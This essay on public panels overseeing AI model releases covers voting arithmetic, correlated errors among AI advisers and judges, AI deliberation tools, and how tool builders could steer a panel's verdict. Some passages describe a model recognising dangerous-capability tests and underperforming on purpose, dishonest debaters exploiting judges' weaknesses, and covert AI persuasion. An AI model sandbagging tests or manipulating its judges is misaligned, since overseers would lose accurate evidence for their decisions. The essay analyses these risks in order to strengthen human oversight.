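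The p in the formula is a voter's chance of being right on the question at hand, whereas the figure from experiments is an average over many questions. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time on three questions out of ten and 40 per cent on the other seven, for an average of 55 per cent. A majority vote of 1,001 such people would almost certainly get the three easy questions right and the other seven wrong. The group would score 30 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for each member alone.

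Carro and colleagues' data show a milder version of this problem. Across the three groups who read a debate on their own question, accuracy rose from 65 to 70 per cent among people who began with the correct general belief about the technology and from 28 to 44 per cent among those who began with the mistaken one. Debate helped the mistaken people much more, but they were still wrong more often than right. In a large electorate made up only of such people, the majority vote would be wrong almost every time, before or after the debate.

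Real electorates include people with the mistaken belief and people with the correct one. At these rates, the majority goes wrong without a debate once about 40 per cent of voters hold the mistaken belief, and after a debate only once about 77 per cent do. These thresholds are rough because they come from 143 people with the mistaken belief and 181 with the correct one. They still suggest that debate could protect an electorate against a common misconception, but not against one that nearly everybody shares.

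One version of the theorem covers voters who do badly on some questions. It requires that, for any margin, questions people get right with probability one half plus that margin are at least as common as questions they get right with probability one half minus it. Larger groups then still do better, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, at roughly the share of questions where the evidence doesn't mislead people. But if a dishonest debater steers the panel to a leaf that each member has only a 45 per cent chance of judging correctly, adding jurors helps the dishonest side, because a panel of 101 has a 16 per cent chance of getting it right.

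### When voters share an adviser

Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but they do not make votes independent. Voters who have never met may still rely on the same evidence or the same misleading witness, and then they tend to be wrong together. Panel members who read the same safety case and debates are in this position. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI-assisted forecasting, describes a new influence of this kind, a single authoritative source that is always available and that many people consult privately.

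A small calculation shows how few followers a common adviser needs to decide a vote. Suppose a share d of voters adopt whatever the adviser, a single AI system, tells them. The rest vote independently, and each is right with probability p, which is above one half. In a large electorate, random variation averages out, so the expected vote shares determine the outcome.

When the adviser is right, the right answer receives d + (1 − d)p of the votes, which is always a majority. When the adviser is wrong, the right answer receives only (1 − d)p, and it wins only if

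(1 − d)p > 1/2, which is the same as d < 1 − 1/(2p).

If each independent voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right (p = 0.55), the right answer loses on average once more than about 9 per cent of voters follow the same mistaken adviser. For example, if 100 voters out of 1,000 follow the adviser, an average of 495 of the other 900 vote correctly, and the right answer loses by 495 votes to 505. At p = 0.75 the limit is 33 per cent, because the independent voters give the right answer a larger lead.

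Below the limit, the electorate is right whatever the adviser recommends, but above it the electorate is right only when the adviser is. If the adviser is right on 80 per cent of such questions, so is the electorate, even though nine-tenths of the voters ignored the adviser and a majority vote among them alone would have been right almost every time.

This is not always bad. If the independent voters are right only 45 per cent of the time, a good adviser can correct the majority with a following of just over 9 per cent. In both cases the electorate ends up exactly as accurate as its adviser. That is an improvement only if the adviser is more accurate than the majority would have been without it, and voters may have no way to tell.

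In smaller groups the change is gradual. With 1,001 voters at p = 0.55 and an adviser who is wrong, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time if 50 voters follow the adviser, 37 per cent if 100 do and 1 per cent if 150 do.

Voting theorists have studied this situation since 1989 as the "opinion leader" model. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) credits *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) with finding the exact limit when the adviser is more or less accurate than the voters. Karge also calculates that if the adviser is as accurate as the voters and each voter follows it with probability d, the correlation between any two votes is d². At the 9 per cent limit that is 0.008, so a researcher comparing pairs of ballots would find almost no sign that one adviser was settling the results.

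The calculation also shows a problem with AI assistance, which can raise p and d together. Suppose an assistant raises the accuracy of independent voters from 55 to 65 per cent, while a quarter of the electorate copies its answer. When the assistant is wrong, the right answer gets only 0.75 × 0.65, or 49 per cent of the votes, and loses, even though the independent voters have become better judges.

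Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that people could follow a model's answers to a large extent. After talking to the model, people had the right answer on 38 per cent of the questions it got wrong and about 82 per cent of those it got right. If a large electorate behaved like this on every question, it would nearly always choose the model's answer, and so would be right 75 per cent of the time, as the model was. These percentages are averages, though, and people may well resist a model's errors more on some questions than on others.

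### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Citizens could use different AI systems. Suppose 12 per cent of voters follow AI advisers, split equally among three systems, and the other voters are right 55 per cent of the time. The right answer then wins the vote unless all three systems are wrong. If each system errs on one question in ten, that happens once in a thousand questions when their errors are independent, and once in ten when they always err together.

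Research on panels of AI judges suggests that the errors of current systems are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

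The panel was right on 72 per cent of the items in the main test, whereas a panel of independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91 per cent of the time, which is a useful signal but much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel in that test and better in two others. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

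Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. It also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

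People seem to share fewer errors. On the same sentence tasks, Kohli's estimate for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison is biased toward people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake most people make would count as correct.

Citizens who consult several advisers must also interpret how far those advisers agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often users would see advisers disagree even in ideal conditions. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent from it in 61 per cent of cases. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 94 per cent of cases overall, but in only 85 per cent when the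 split is eight to six. A panel member is therefore right to become less sure after a narrow split. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because it looks the same whether the advisers are all right or all share an error.

### Voting and talking

Carro and colleagues tested group judgement directly, although their voting results come from a reanalysis of answers from people who had each read a debate alone. They sorted 216 of these people into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate. They then took each group's majority answer and, in a second version, gave more weight to people who reported more confidence.

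| Method | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These are the highest final scores for human judges in the study, and both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.028). Most of the improvement comes from the debates, not the voting. At individual accuracies of 48 per cent before the debate and 59 per cent after it, the theorem predicts 47 and 63 per cent for independent groups of three, close to the majority-vote figures. Voting before the debate may even have made judgement slightly worse, as the theorem predicts when most individuals are wrong. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence amounts to two groups out of 72, so it could easily be luck.

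The split between beliefs also appears in groups. After the debate, groups in which most members began with the correct general belief were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for groups in which most began with the mistaken one.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, while a coordinator posted neutral prompts. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the chat and 62.2 after it, and about as many people switched to the wrong answer as to the right one. In the other condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that chance could explain. Over the whole session, confidence rose from 56 to 71 out of 100 in the first condition and from 63 to 76 in the second.

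Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which even one minute of discussion in small groups improved collective accuracy. Discussion helps when members bring different information or ways of thinking. It may have helped Carro's participants less because they knew little about the subject and had just read the same three rounds of argument. A panel whose members had examined different parts of a safety case would have more to share.

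The researchers ran similar tests with AI judges instructed to hold correct or mistaken beliefs. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the judges had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

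Diverse panels, in which the judges had different personas and ran on up to five different models, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent, and minority judges who were wrong now changed their minds more often than those who were right. The experiment varied the models and the personas together, so it does not show which helped. The researchers also did not test voting without discussion in diverse panels.

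### Juries with different blind spots

Diversity may matter even more when a debater is looking for the judge's weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a diverse jury as a remedy for judge hacking. A dishonest debater would then have to fool most of the jurors, not just one.

The common-adviser formula gives a rough estimate of how well voting protects against a trick, if the trick is treated as an adviser who is always wrong and whom the fooled jurors follow. If jurors are otherwise right 59 per cent of the time, a large jury can withstand a trick that works on fewer than about 15 per cent of them. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, it can withstand one that works on up to a third. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, slanted speeches had an 8.6-point effect, which would take jurors from 59 per cent to about 50, where a bigger jury adds nothing. The figures come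 from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that ordinary rhetoric could cancel most of the benefit of voting.

A diverse jury helps if one juror is swayed by long speeches, another by technical language and a third by whatever comes first, so that no single trick sways enough of them to change the verdict. But a debater can write a long, technical speech with a strong opening to sway all three. It can also look for weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, and adding jurors would not help against those.

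Choosing jurors by lot should produce a wider mix of backgrounds than choosing them by qualification. Specialists share training, concepts and methods, which can lead them to make the same errors, whereas randomly chosen residents have less in common. This diversity helps a lay panel only on questions where its members are right more often than not, and the benefit disappears if they all prepare with the same AI assistant, because they then share a blind spot. Giving them different assistants would help less than it seems if nine AI judges provide about as much independent information as two.

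### A panel or an electorate

If 301 independent panel members are each right 59 per cent of the time, their majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so having a whole country vote on the model's release would add almost no accuracy. The remaining risk is that voters make the same mistake because they share a misconception or an adviser, and a larger electorate drawn from the same population has the same problem.

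A large electorate also has less time per question. If each member of a panel of 101 spends an hour following one dispute through a safety case, the total is 101 hours. For 40 million voters, it is 40 million hours, or more than 20,000 working years, for every model that needs approval. Most voters would have little incentive to spend the hour. Asking an AI system how to vote would be quicker, and the share of voters following the same system could easily pass 9 per cent without anyone trying to influence them.

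A panel can control this better. Its organisers can pay members for their time and have them record a verdict before they see any AI system's recommendation. They would then know how many members changed their minds to match it. They could also count these independent first verdicts alongside the AI system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining human and AI judgements this way.

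Members' attention is still limited, so collecting more votes on each question means covering fewer questions per hour. The two-hour workload under Li and colleagues' protocol assumes that only one person judges each leaf. If members are right about a leaf 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, having five members judge each leaf and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to just under 1 per cent, but raise each member's work from two hours to ten. If all five rely on the same AI summary of the leaf and it is wrong, the extra eight hours help very little.

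## What do AI deliberation tools add to citizens' judgement?

Debate and amplification aim to help people reach the right answer. Researchers have built other AI tools that help citizens learn about an issue, discuss it or find a position they can share, and have tried some on many thousands of people. Such a tool can increase people's knowledge, their agreement with one another, or the accuracy of their verdicts.

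An improvement in one need not bring the others. A hundred panel members could agree unanimously that an unsound safety case is sound. They could all learn a good deal about biological weapons and still misjudge the one step on which the safety case depends. Sorted by what they mainly deliver, the tools look like this:

| Tool | What it does | What it mainly delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Drafts a statement that a small group can accept | Agreement |
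| Polis | Maps how participants' opinions cluster | A picture of where people agree and divide |
| Generative social choice | Writes a short list of statements that together represent a population | A picture of what people think |
| Online deliberative polls | Software moderates small-group discussions | Knowledge and considered opinions |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Uses public input to write principles for an AI model | Public values in a form a developer can use |
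| Ordinary chatbots | Answer a citizen's questions | Knowledge |

None of them has accuracy on a disputed technical question as its main purpose.

### Drafting a statement a group can share

Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to one another, and each question took about 15 minutes:

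1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, and returns the best drafts.
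5. Members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, and members rank those too.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the election contributed most to members' endorsement of the statements.

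The 2024 team compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but its advantage remained after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a skilled mediator.

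Groups also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points after the AI-mediated rounds. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation matters more than whether the mediator is an AI.

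The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change. These are largely questions of value, so nobody can score the shifts as right or wrong. The assembly also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that usually come before discussion. Tessler and colleagues state that the machine cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

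A tool that treats minorities fairly on questions of values may work poorly on questions of fact. The first group statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, exactly their average share of the group, and the weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. That seems fair when people want different things. But suppose four members of a group think the tests in a safety case were adequate, and the fifth has noticed that a test record is missing. Her point should settle the matter however few people share it. She can raise it at the critique stage, but the machine does not check whether it is true.

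Later work has tried to extend the method to larger groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) imagine a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. If the model instead drew a single statement directly from a thousand opinions, people would struggle to tell whether it had invented some of those opinions. The researchers call this a scalable oversight problem and suggest AI critiques and debate as possible remedies, so a tool for helping citizens oversee AI would itself need oversight by similar methods.

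In a more radical version, citizens need not be present. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and then writes opinions and ranks statements on the user's behalf. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity was 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the closest possible match), although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. When agents did not know their users' views, they may have used the underlying model's instead, which would undo the independence that makes a large vote reliable.

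Critics also question the aim of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool that lets people practise finding consensus with AI personas instead of having a system write it for them. Public reluctance is another obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were less willing to join a discussion if AI performed tasks in it, and expected the discussion to be worse.

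### Mapping opinion and moderating discussion

On Polis, participants post short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements unite or divide the groups. Low and colleagues contrast this with the Habermas Machine, which looks for one position the group can act on. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes how the Recursive Public project, which built on a Taiwanese consultation scheme, used Polis to collect views on AI policy. A language model then summarised the arguments and grouped similar ones. The process produced a list of priorities and, after a second round on one of them, a set of policy guidelines.

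Generative Social Choice, by Sara Fish and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to write new options and predict how much each participant would like them, whereas ordinary voting theory picks from a fixed list. The goal is a short list that leaves out no large, like-minded group. If the release panel wanted five statements to represent its hundred members, for instance, any twenty with similar views would be entitled to one they could support. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The test measured how accurately the statements reflected participants' views, but not whether those views were correct.

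Deliberative polls come closest to informing people as well. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the 1990s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Participants often change their preferences and know more afterwards. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that replaces the human moderator with software. The software manages the order of speakers, privately prompts quiet members, and suggests arguments the group has barely discussed. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

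In a randomised comparison in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person with a human moderator, met by video with one, or used the platform without one. An audio-only comparison in Nepal gave mostly similar results. Software can therefore probably replace the moderator at much lower cost. But the comparisons measured how far opinions shifted, not whether they became more accurate. Any gain in knowledge may also come more from the briefings and experts than from the moderator, and someone would still have to write a fair briefing on a safety case with a million steps.

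Companies have also used public input to shape AI systems. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, Anthropic drew on public input for a "constitution", a written set of principles for its model to follow. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, welcomes this and similar projects by Meta and OpenAI, but would prefer the public's influence to depend less on corporate goodwill. Projects like these could record what people want from a model, such as refusing to help with weapons, but public input cannot settle the technical question of whether the finished model does refuse.

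### What people learn from a chatbot

The best evidence on knowledge comes from randomised trials of ordinary chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a main trial in which 1,147 people in the United Kingdom rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

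Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the chatbot did about as well as the search engine. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). The interval extends beyond ±0.05, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the trial does not rule out a modest difference between the methods. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

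In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to flatter users or to persuade them of a randomly chosen view did not measurably change what the participants came to believe. That is reassuring, but the sessions were short and the models are now old. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the trials, cautions that models are becoming more persuasive and that the pattern may change.

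Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

Conversation can also move people away from the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies how short exchanges with GPT-4 reduce belief in conspiracy theories, while *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) finds that models can also increase it. What a panel member learns from a chatbot therefore depends on the system's objective.

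All these trials used claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false and that a person could look up. A false step in a company's safety case is harder to check. A citizen may find out online how laboratories test models for dangerous knowledge, but not whether this company's model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

### Advisers to an assembly, or help for public debate

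Špecián is the most hopeful about using AI in formal decisions. He considers an assembly of several hundred elected representatives that consults experts, deliberates and then votes by majority. He would replace the human experts with language models. Human experts are scarce, often hard for outsiders to understand, and under pressure from interest groups and colleagues. A model is available to every member at any hour, can explain a technical paper in everyday language, and can connect different disciplines.

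He relies on the other two stages as a check. A member who repeats a model's claim in the chamber must defend it to colleagues, and the discussion can expose invented facts and hidden value judgements. He expects the remaining mistakes to be mostly random and to differ from member to member, so they should cancel out in the vote. He also expects private consultation to make members more independent, since today they all hear the same testimony.

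The weak point is the claim that the remaining mistakes are random. Kohli's AI judges often made the same mistakes as each other, and if every member's model makes the same mistake, nobody in the chamber has a reason to challenge it. Špecián does propose using several independent models, staging debates between them, and publishing dissenting opinions next to the main advice, an idea he takes from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk. Dissents seem especially useful for a release panel, because members could see which steps somebody had disputed.

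Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions. In their view, democracy must let people with opposed interests live together, and the losers of a vote accept the result partly because they can see how it was reached. Anyone can follow a count of hands, but nobody can retrace how a model turned a hundred opinions into one statement, and a second run might produce a different one. They also doubt that the experimental results would carry over to real politics, because participants had little at stake and behaved like jurors. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where models could help people find information, translate and simplify official language, and moderate online discussion.

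This argument is strongest for the value judgements in a release decision. If a panel accepted an AI-written compromise on how much risk to tolerate without voting on it, the losing side would have little reason to respect the result. The argument is weaker for the technical part, because a panel without AI would leave most of a million steps unread. Lazar and Manuali do accept AI summaries of public consultations in principle, if they are accurate. They cite evidence that models tend to reproduce common points and miss rare but important ones, though it dates from 2024 or earlier. A model summarising a safety case might miss a flaw in the same way.

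Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think the discussion focuses too much on small panels of citizens who are chosen by lot and leave when the task is done. They see democracy as a long-running contest between organised groups, in which losers keep to the rules because they may win next time. People work out what they want within parties, churches, unions and movements, and learn to compromise by dealing with the same opponents repeatedly. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine new and potentially important, but want to know whether it could help such groups, which have interests of their own.

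The two camps draw different lessons from the American debate over who should receive donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for many years over the allocation formula, as David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Tessler and colleagues (2026) praise the result and call the slowness of the process the only serious limitation, which AI might remove. Farrell and Han argue that the years of contact turned hostile groups into a community able to settle the question.

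The kidney debate is relevant to competence as well as legitimacy. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but then had to share the discussion with patients, who had a strong reason to learn. A lasting group of people who follow every release by an AI company could likewise build up knowledge that a new panel lacks, such as which kinds of test have misled people before. But it would attract people with strong views and time to spare, whereas a lottery also reaches people who would never volunteer. A panel chosen by lottery could hear evidence from lasting groups but let only its own members vote.

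### Values and technical claims in the release decision

These tools look most useful before the panel reads the safety case. Organisers could run Polis among thousands of residents to learn which harms worry them, and use generative social choice to turn the results into a few competing rules for deciding on a release. The panel could then discuss the rules, have the Habermas Machine draft a compromise, and vote on it by a show of hands. Li and colleagues' debate protocol needs a rule of this kind, fixed in advance, for combining the parts of an argument.

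The compromise would have to be precise. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that some successful statements are vague enough to hide disagreement. Everyone on the panel might endorse "the risk must be very low", but debaters could not apply that rule because it doesn't specify how low the risk must be or who may bear it. Fewer people would endorse a rule that named a probability, but it would settle more questions.

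There is much less evidence that these tools help citizens judge the safety case itself. Suppose it falsely states that the model failed a set of weapons tests because it lacked the ability, when the model had recognised the tests and failed them on purpose. A chatbot could explain to members that models sometimes do this, and a moderating system could encourage a quiet member to voice a doubt. But if nobody has a doubt, the Habermas Machine will help members agree on the company's conclusion. None of the studies of these tools tested whether people became better at spotting a false technical claim that someone was defending. The AI debate experiments tested something close to this and found gains of roughly seven to ten points.

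Researchers could run the missing test with existing tools by giving groups a short safety case with one planted false step. Some groups would use the Habermas Machine or an automated moderator, while members of the others would read alone. Each member would record a private verdict before and after. If agreement rose but accuracy did not, the tools would have made panels more united without making them better judges of the case.

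## Who holds authority when the public relies on tools built by others?

Suppose the panel votes 63 to 37 to allow the release. Its members had the formal right to decide, but somebody else trained the debaters, wrote the software that split up the safety case and designed the screens where members read it. How much of the verdict was the panel's own depends on what this tool builder could have changed.

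### Influence, control and effective authority

A tool builder influences a decision when its choices make one outcome more likely. Teachers, newspapers and expert witnesses influence voters and juries in this way, but we don't usually think they control them. A builder controls a decision when it could get whichever verdict it wanted through the design of its tools. It has effective authority when it controls the decision and the panel cannot detect this or undo it in time. If panel members can notice the steering and switch to other tools, the builder's control may not last beyond one session.

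A company that builds the panel's tools can hold effective authority without using it. If the company is honest, its tools might lead the panel to the right verdict on every release, even though the panel would have reached the wrong one if the company had wanted that. The panel then depends on the company's goodwill, and members can't tell from past good verdicts how long that will last.

Tools that slightly influence each voter can come close to controlling the vote, as the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem shows. If 101 independent members each have an even chance of voting for release, tools that raise that chance to 55 per cent make a majority for release 84 per cent likely. Even a one-point shift makes it 58 per cent likely, or 74 per cent in a body of 1,001. Steering matters most in close cases, because the same shifts change almost nothing when most members already lean strongly one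 way.

### How far AI systems can move people

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on covert steering with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

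The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. That is reassuring about everyday use, but panel members have agreed to sit through arguments, so they are closer to the people in the open conversation. Those people heard only one side, and adding an opponent in a debate should reduce the effect. But panel members will rarely start with a settled view on a safety case, which may make them easier to persuade.

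A human advocate is unlikely to offset an AI's persuasive advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly by supplying more information faster. A warning may help more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labelling a chatbot had only a small effect, but that disclosing its intent to persuade reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. Judges in a debate already know that each side is arguing to win, but they would not know whether the builder favoured one side.

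### The question and the debaters

Somebody has to write the question before a debate can start. "Is the safety case sound?" and "Would this model add to the risks from models already on sale?" concern the same release, but the second is easier to answer in the company's favour if its rivals have released something similar. Training rewards the debaters for winning on the question they receive, so neither gains by objecting that it is the wrong one. The panel or a public body therefore has to write the question itself or keep the right to change it.

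Debate gives more protection against dishonest debaters, because the challenger can win by exposing the defender's lies. A builder that wanted the release to go ahead would have to weaken the challenger, for example by training it less than the defender. The panel would then see a competent-sounding challenger keep losing, just as it would if the safety case were sound.

Omissions are harder to catch. Any fact that bears on the answer helps one side or the other, so one debater always has a reason to mention it. It stays hidden only if that debater does not know it, may not mention it, or is cooperating with its opponent. If one builder made both debaters, they could easily lack the same knowledge or be barred from mentioning the same facts. Suppose the builder filtered detailed biology out of the training data so that its models could not help anyone make a weapon. Neither debater then knows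 that a synthesis in the safety case would work at a lower temperature than the company assumes. The challenger cannot point out the error, even though the defender has not lied and nobody meant to mislead the panel. Training both debaters to refuse questions about the builder's conduct would also hide facts.

### The sources they can read

Debaters can argue only from what they know and what they can look up. Tests of AI voting advice suggest that the available sources can strongly shape an answer. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from three companies during Japan's 2026 lower-house election and asked which party each voter should support. The profiles' policy views mattered most, as they should. Changing one policy view moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage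 points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for gender or region. But all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9 per cent of the seats, to profiles with left-leaning views, although several other parties held similar positions on the issues in the test.

Hall suggests a reason in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post in his newsletter Free Systems. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper that looks like an ordinary one and is free to read online, while major national newspapers restrict the programs AI companies use to collect text. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified the big newspapers correctly but often mistook the party's site for independent journalism. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers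 would have had to vary the sources to confirm it. Hall, who also advises Meta, expects parties to start writing their platforms for AI systems to read.

An official Dutch test had already found a similar bias. Before the October 2025 election, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). If the chatbots had matched profiles to parties correctly, each party would have come first about equally often. Instead, the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in more than 80 per cent with one chatbot. Some parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly (AP, *AP warns*, 2025). International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports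 democracy, reports that the authority called the chatbots clearly but not deliberately biased.

The most detailed test shows both a benefit and a bias. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on tax, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them, and asked it to recommend a party. They compared its choice with the person's actual vote and with the party a simple formula picked from experts' ratings of party positions.

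For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and for about 12 per cent it chose one further away. The average gain was 43 per cent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 per cent larger for those with the least schooling than for those with the most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, compared with about 19 per cent under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why. The voters who gained most from the advice were probably also the least able to notice that it favoured one party.

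None of these tests involved real conversations, so they do not show how many votes such advice would change. The models also had no opponent. A second system arguing for another left-wing Japanese party could have pointed out that that party's positions were just as close to the voter's, but it could not have quoted newspaper articles that neither system could open.

A company holds most of the sources for its own safety case. If it ran eleven rounds of tests and handed over the records of only ten, both debaters would be missing the same round. A challenger might still notice a gap in the numbering, so a panel should insist on a complete index of the records, even if some are confidential.

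### From splitting the question to counting the votes

Debate also offers some protection when the defender splits up a claim, because the challenger can object that the parts do not support the whole. But the builder writes the rules for splitting claims, including where the splitting stops. Suppose the rules let debaters split a claim about testing until they reach a test report, which the panel must then accept as accurate. The panel then cannot consider whether the model recognised the test and failed it on purpose, however well the challenger argues.

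The builder also chooses the speaking order, which may have moved verdicts a good deal in the detective-story debates. It writes the summaries, sets the time limits and decides whether panel members have to click to see a reply. The debaters exchange text without seeing the screen, so they cannot object to its design. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as selective presentation of facts, can add up to considerable influence, and that users may not notice because they regard the tool as neutral. Organisers could detect some of this influence by showing each half of the panel the same debate in a different layout.

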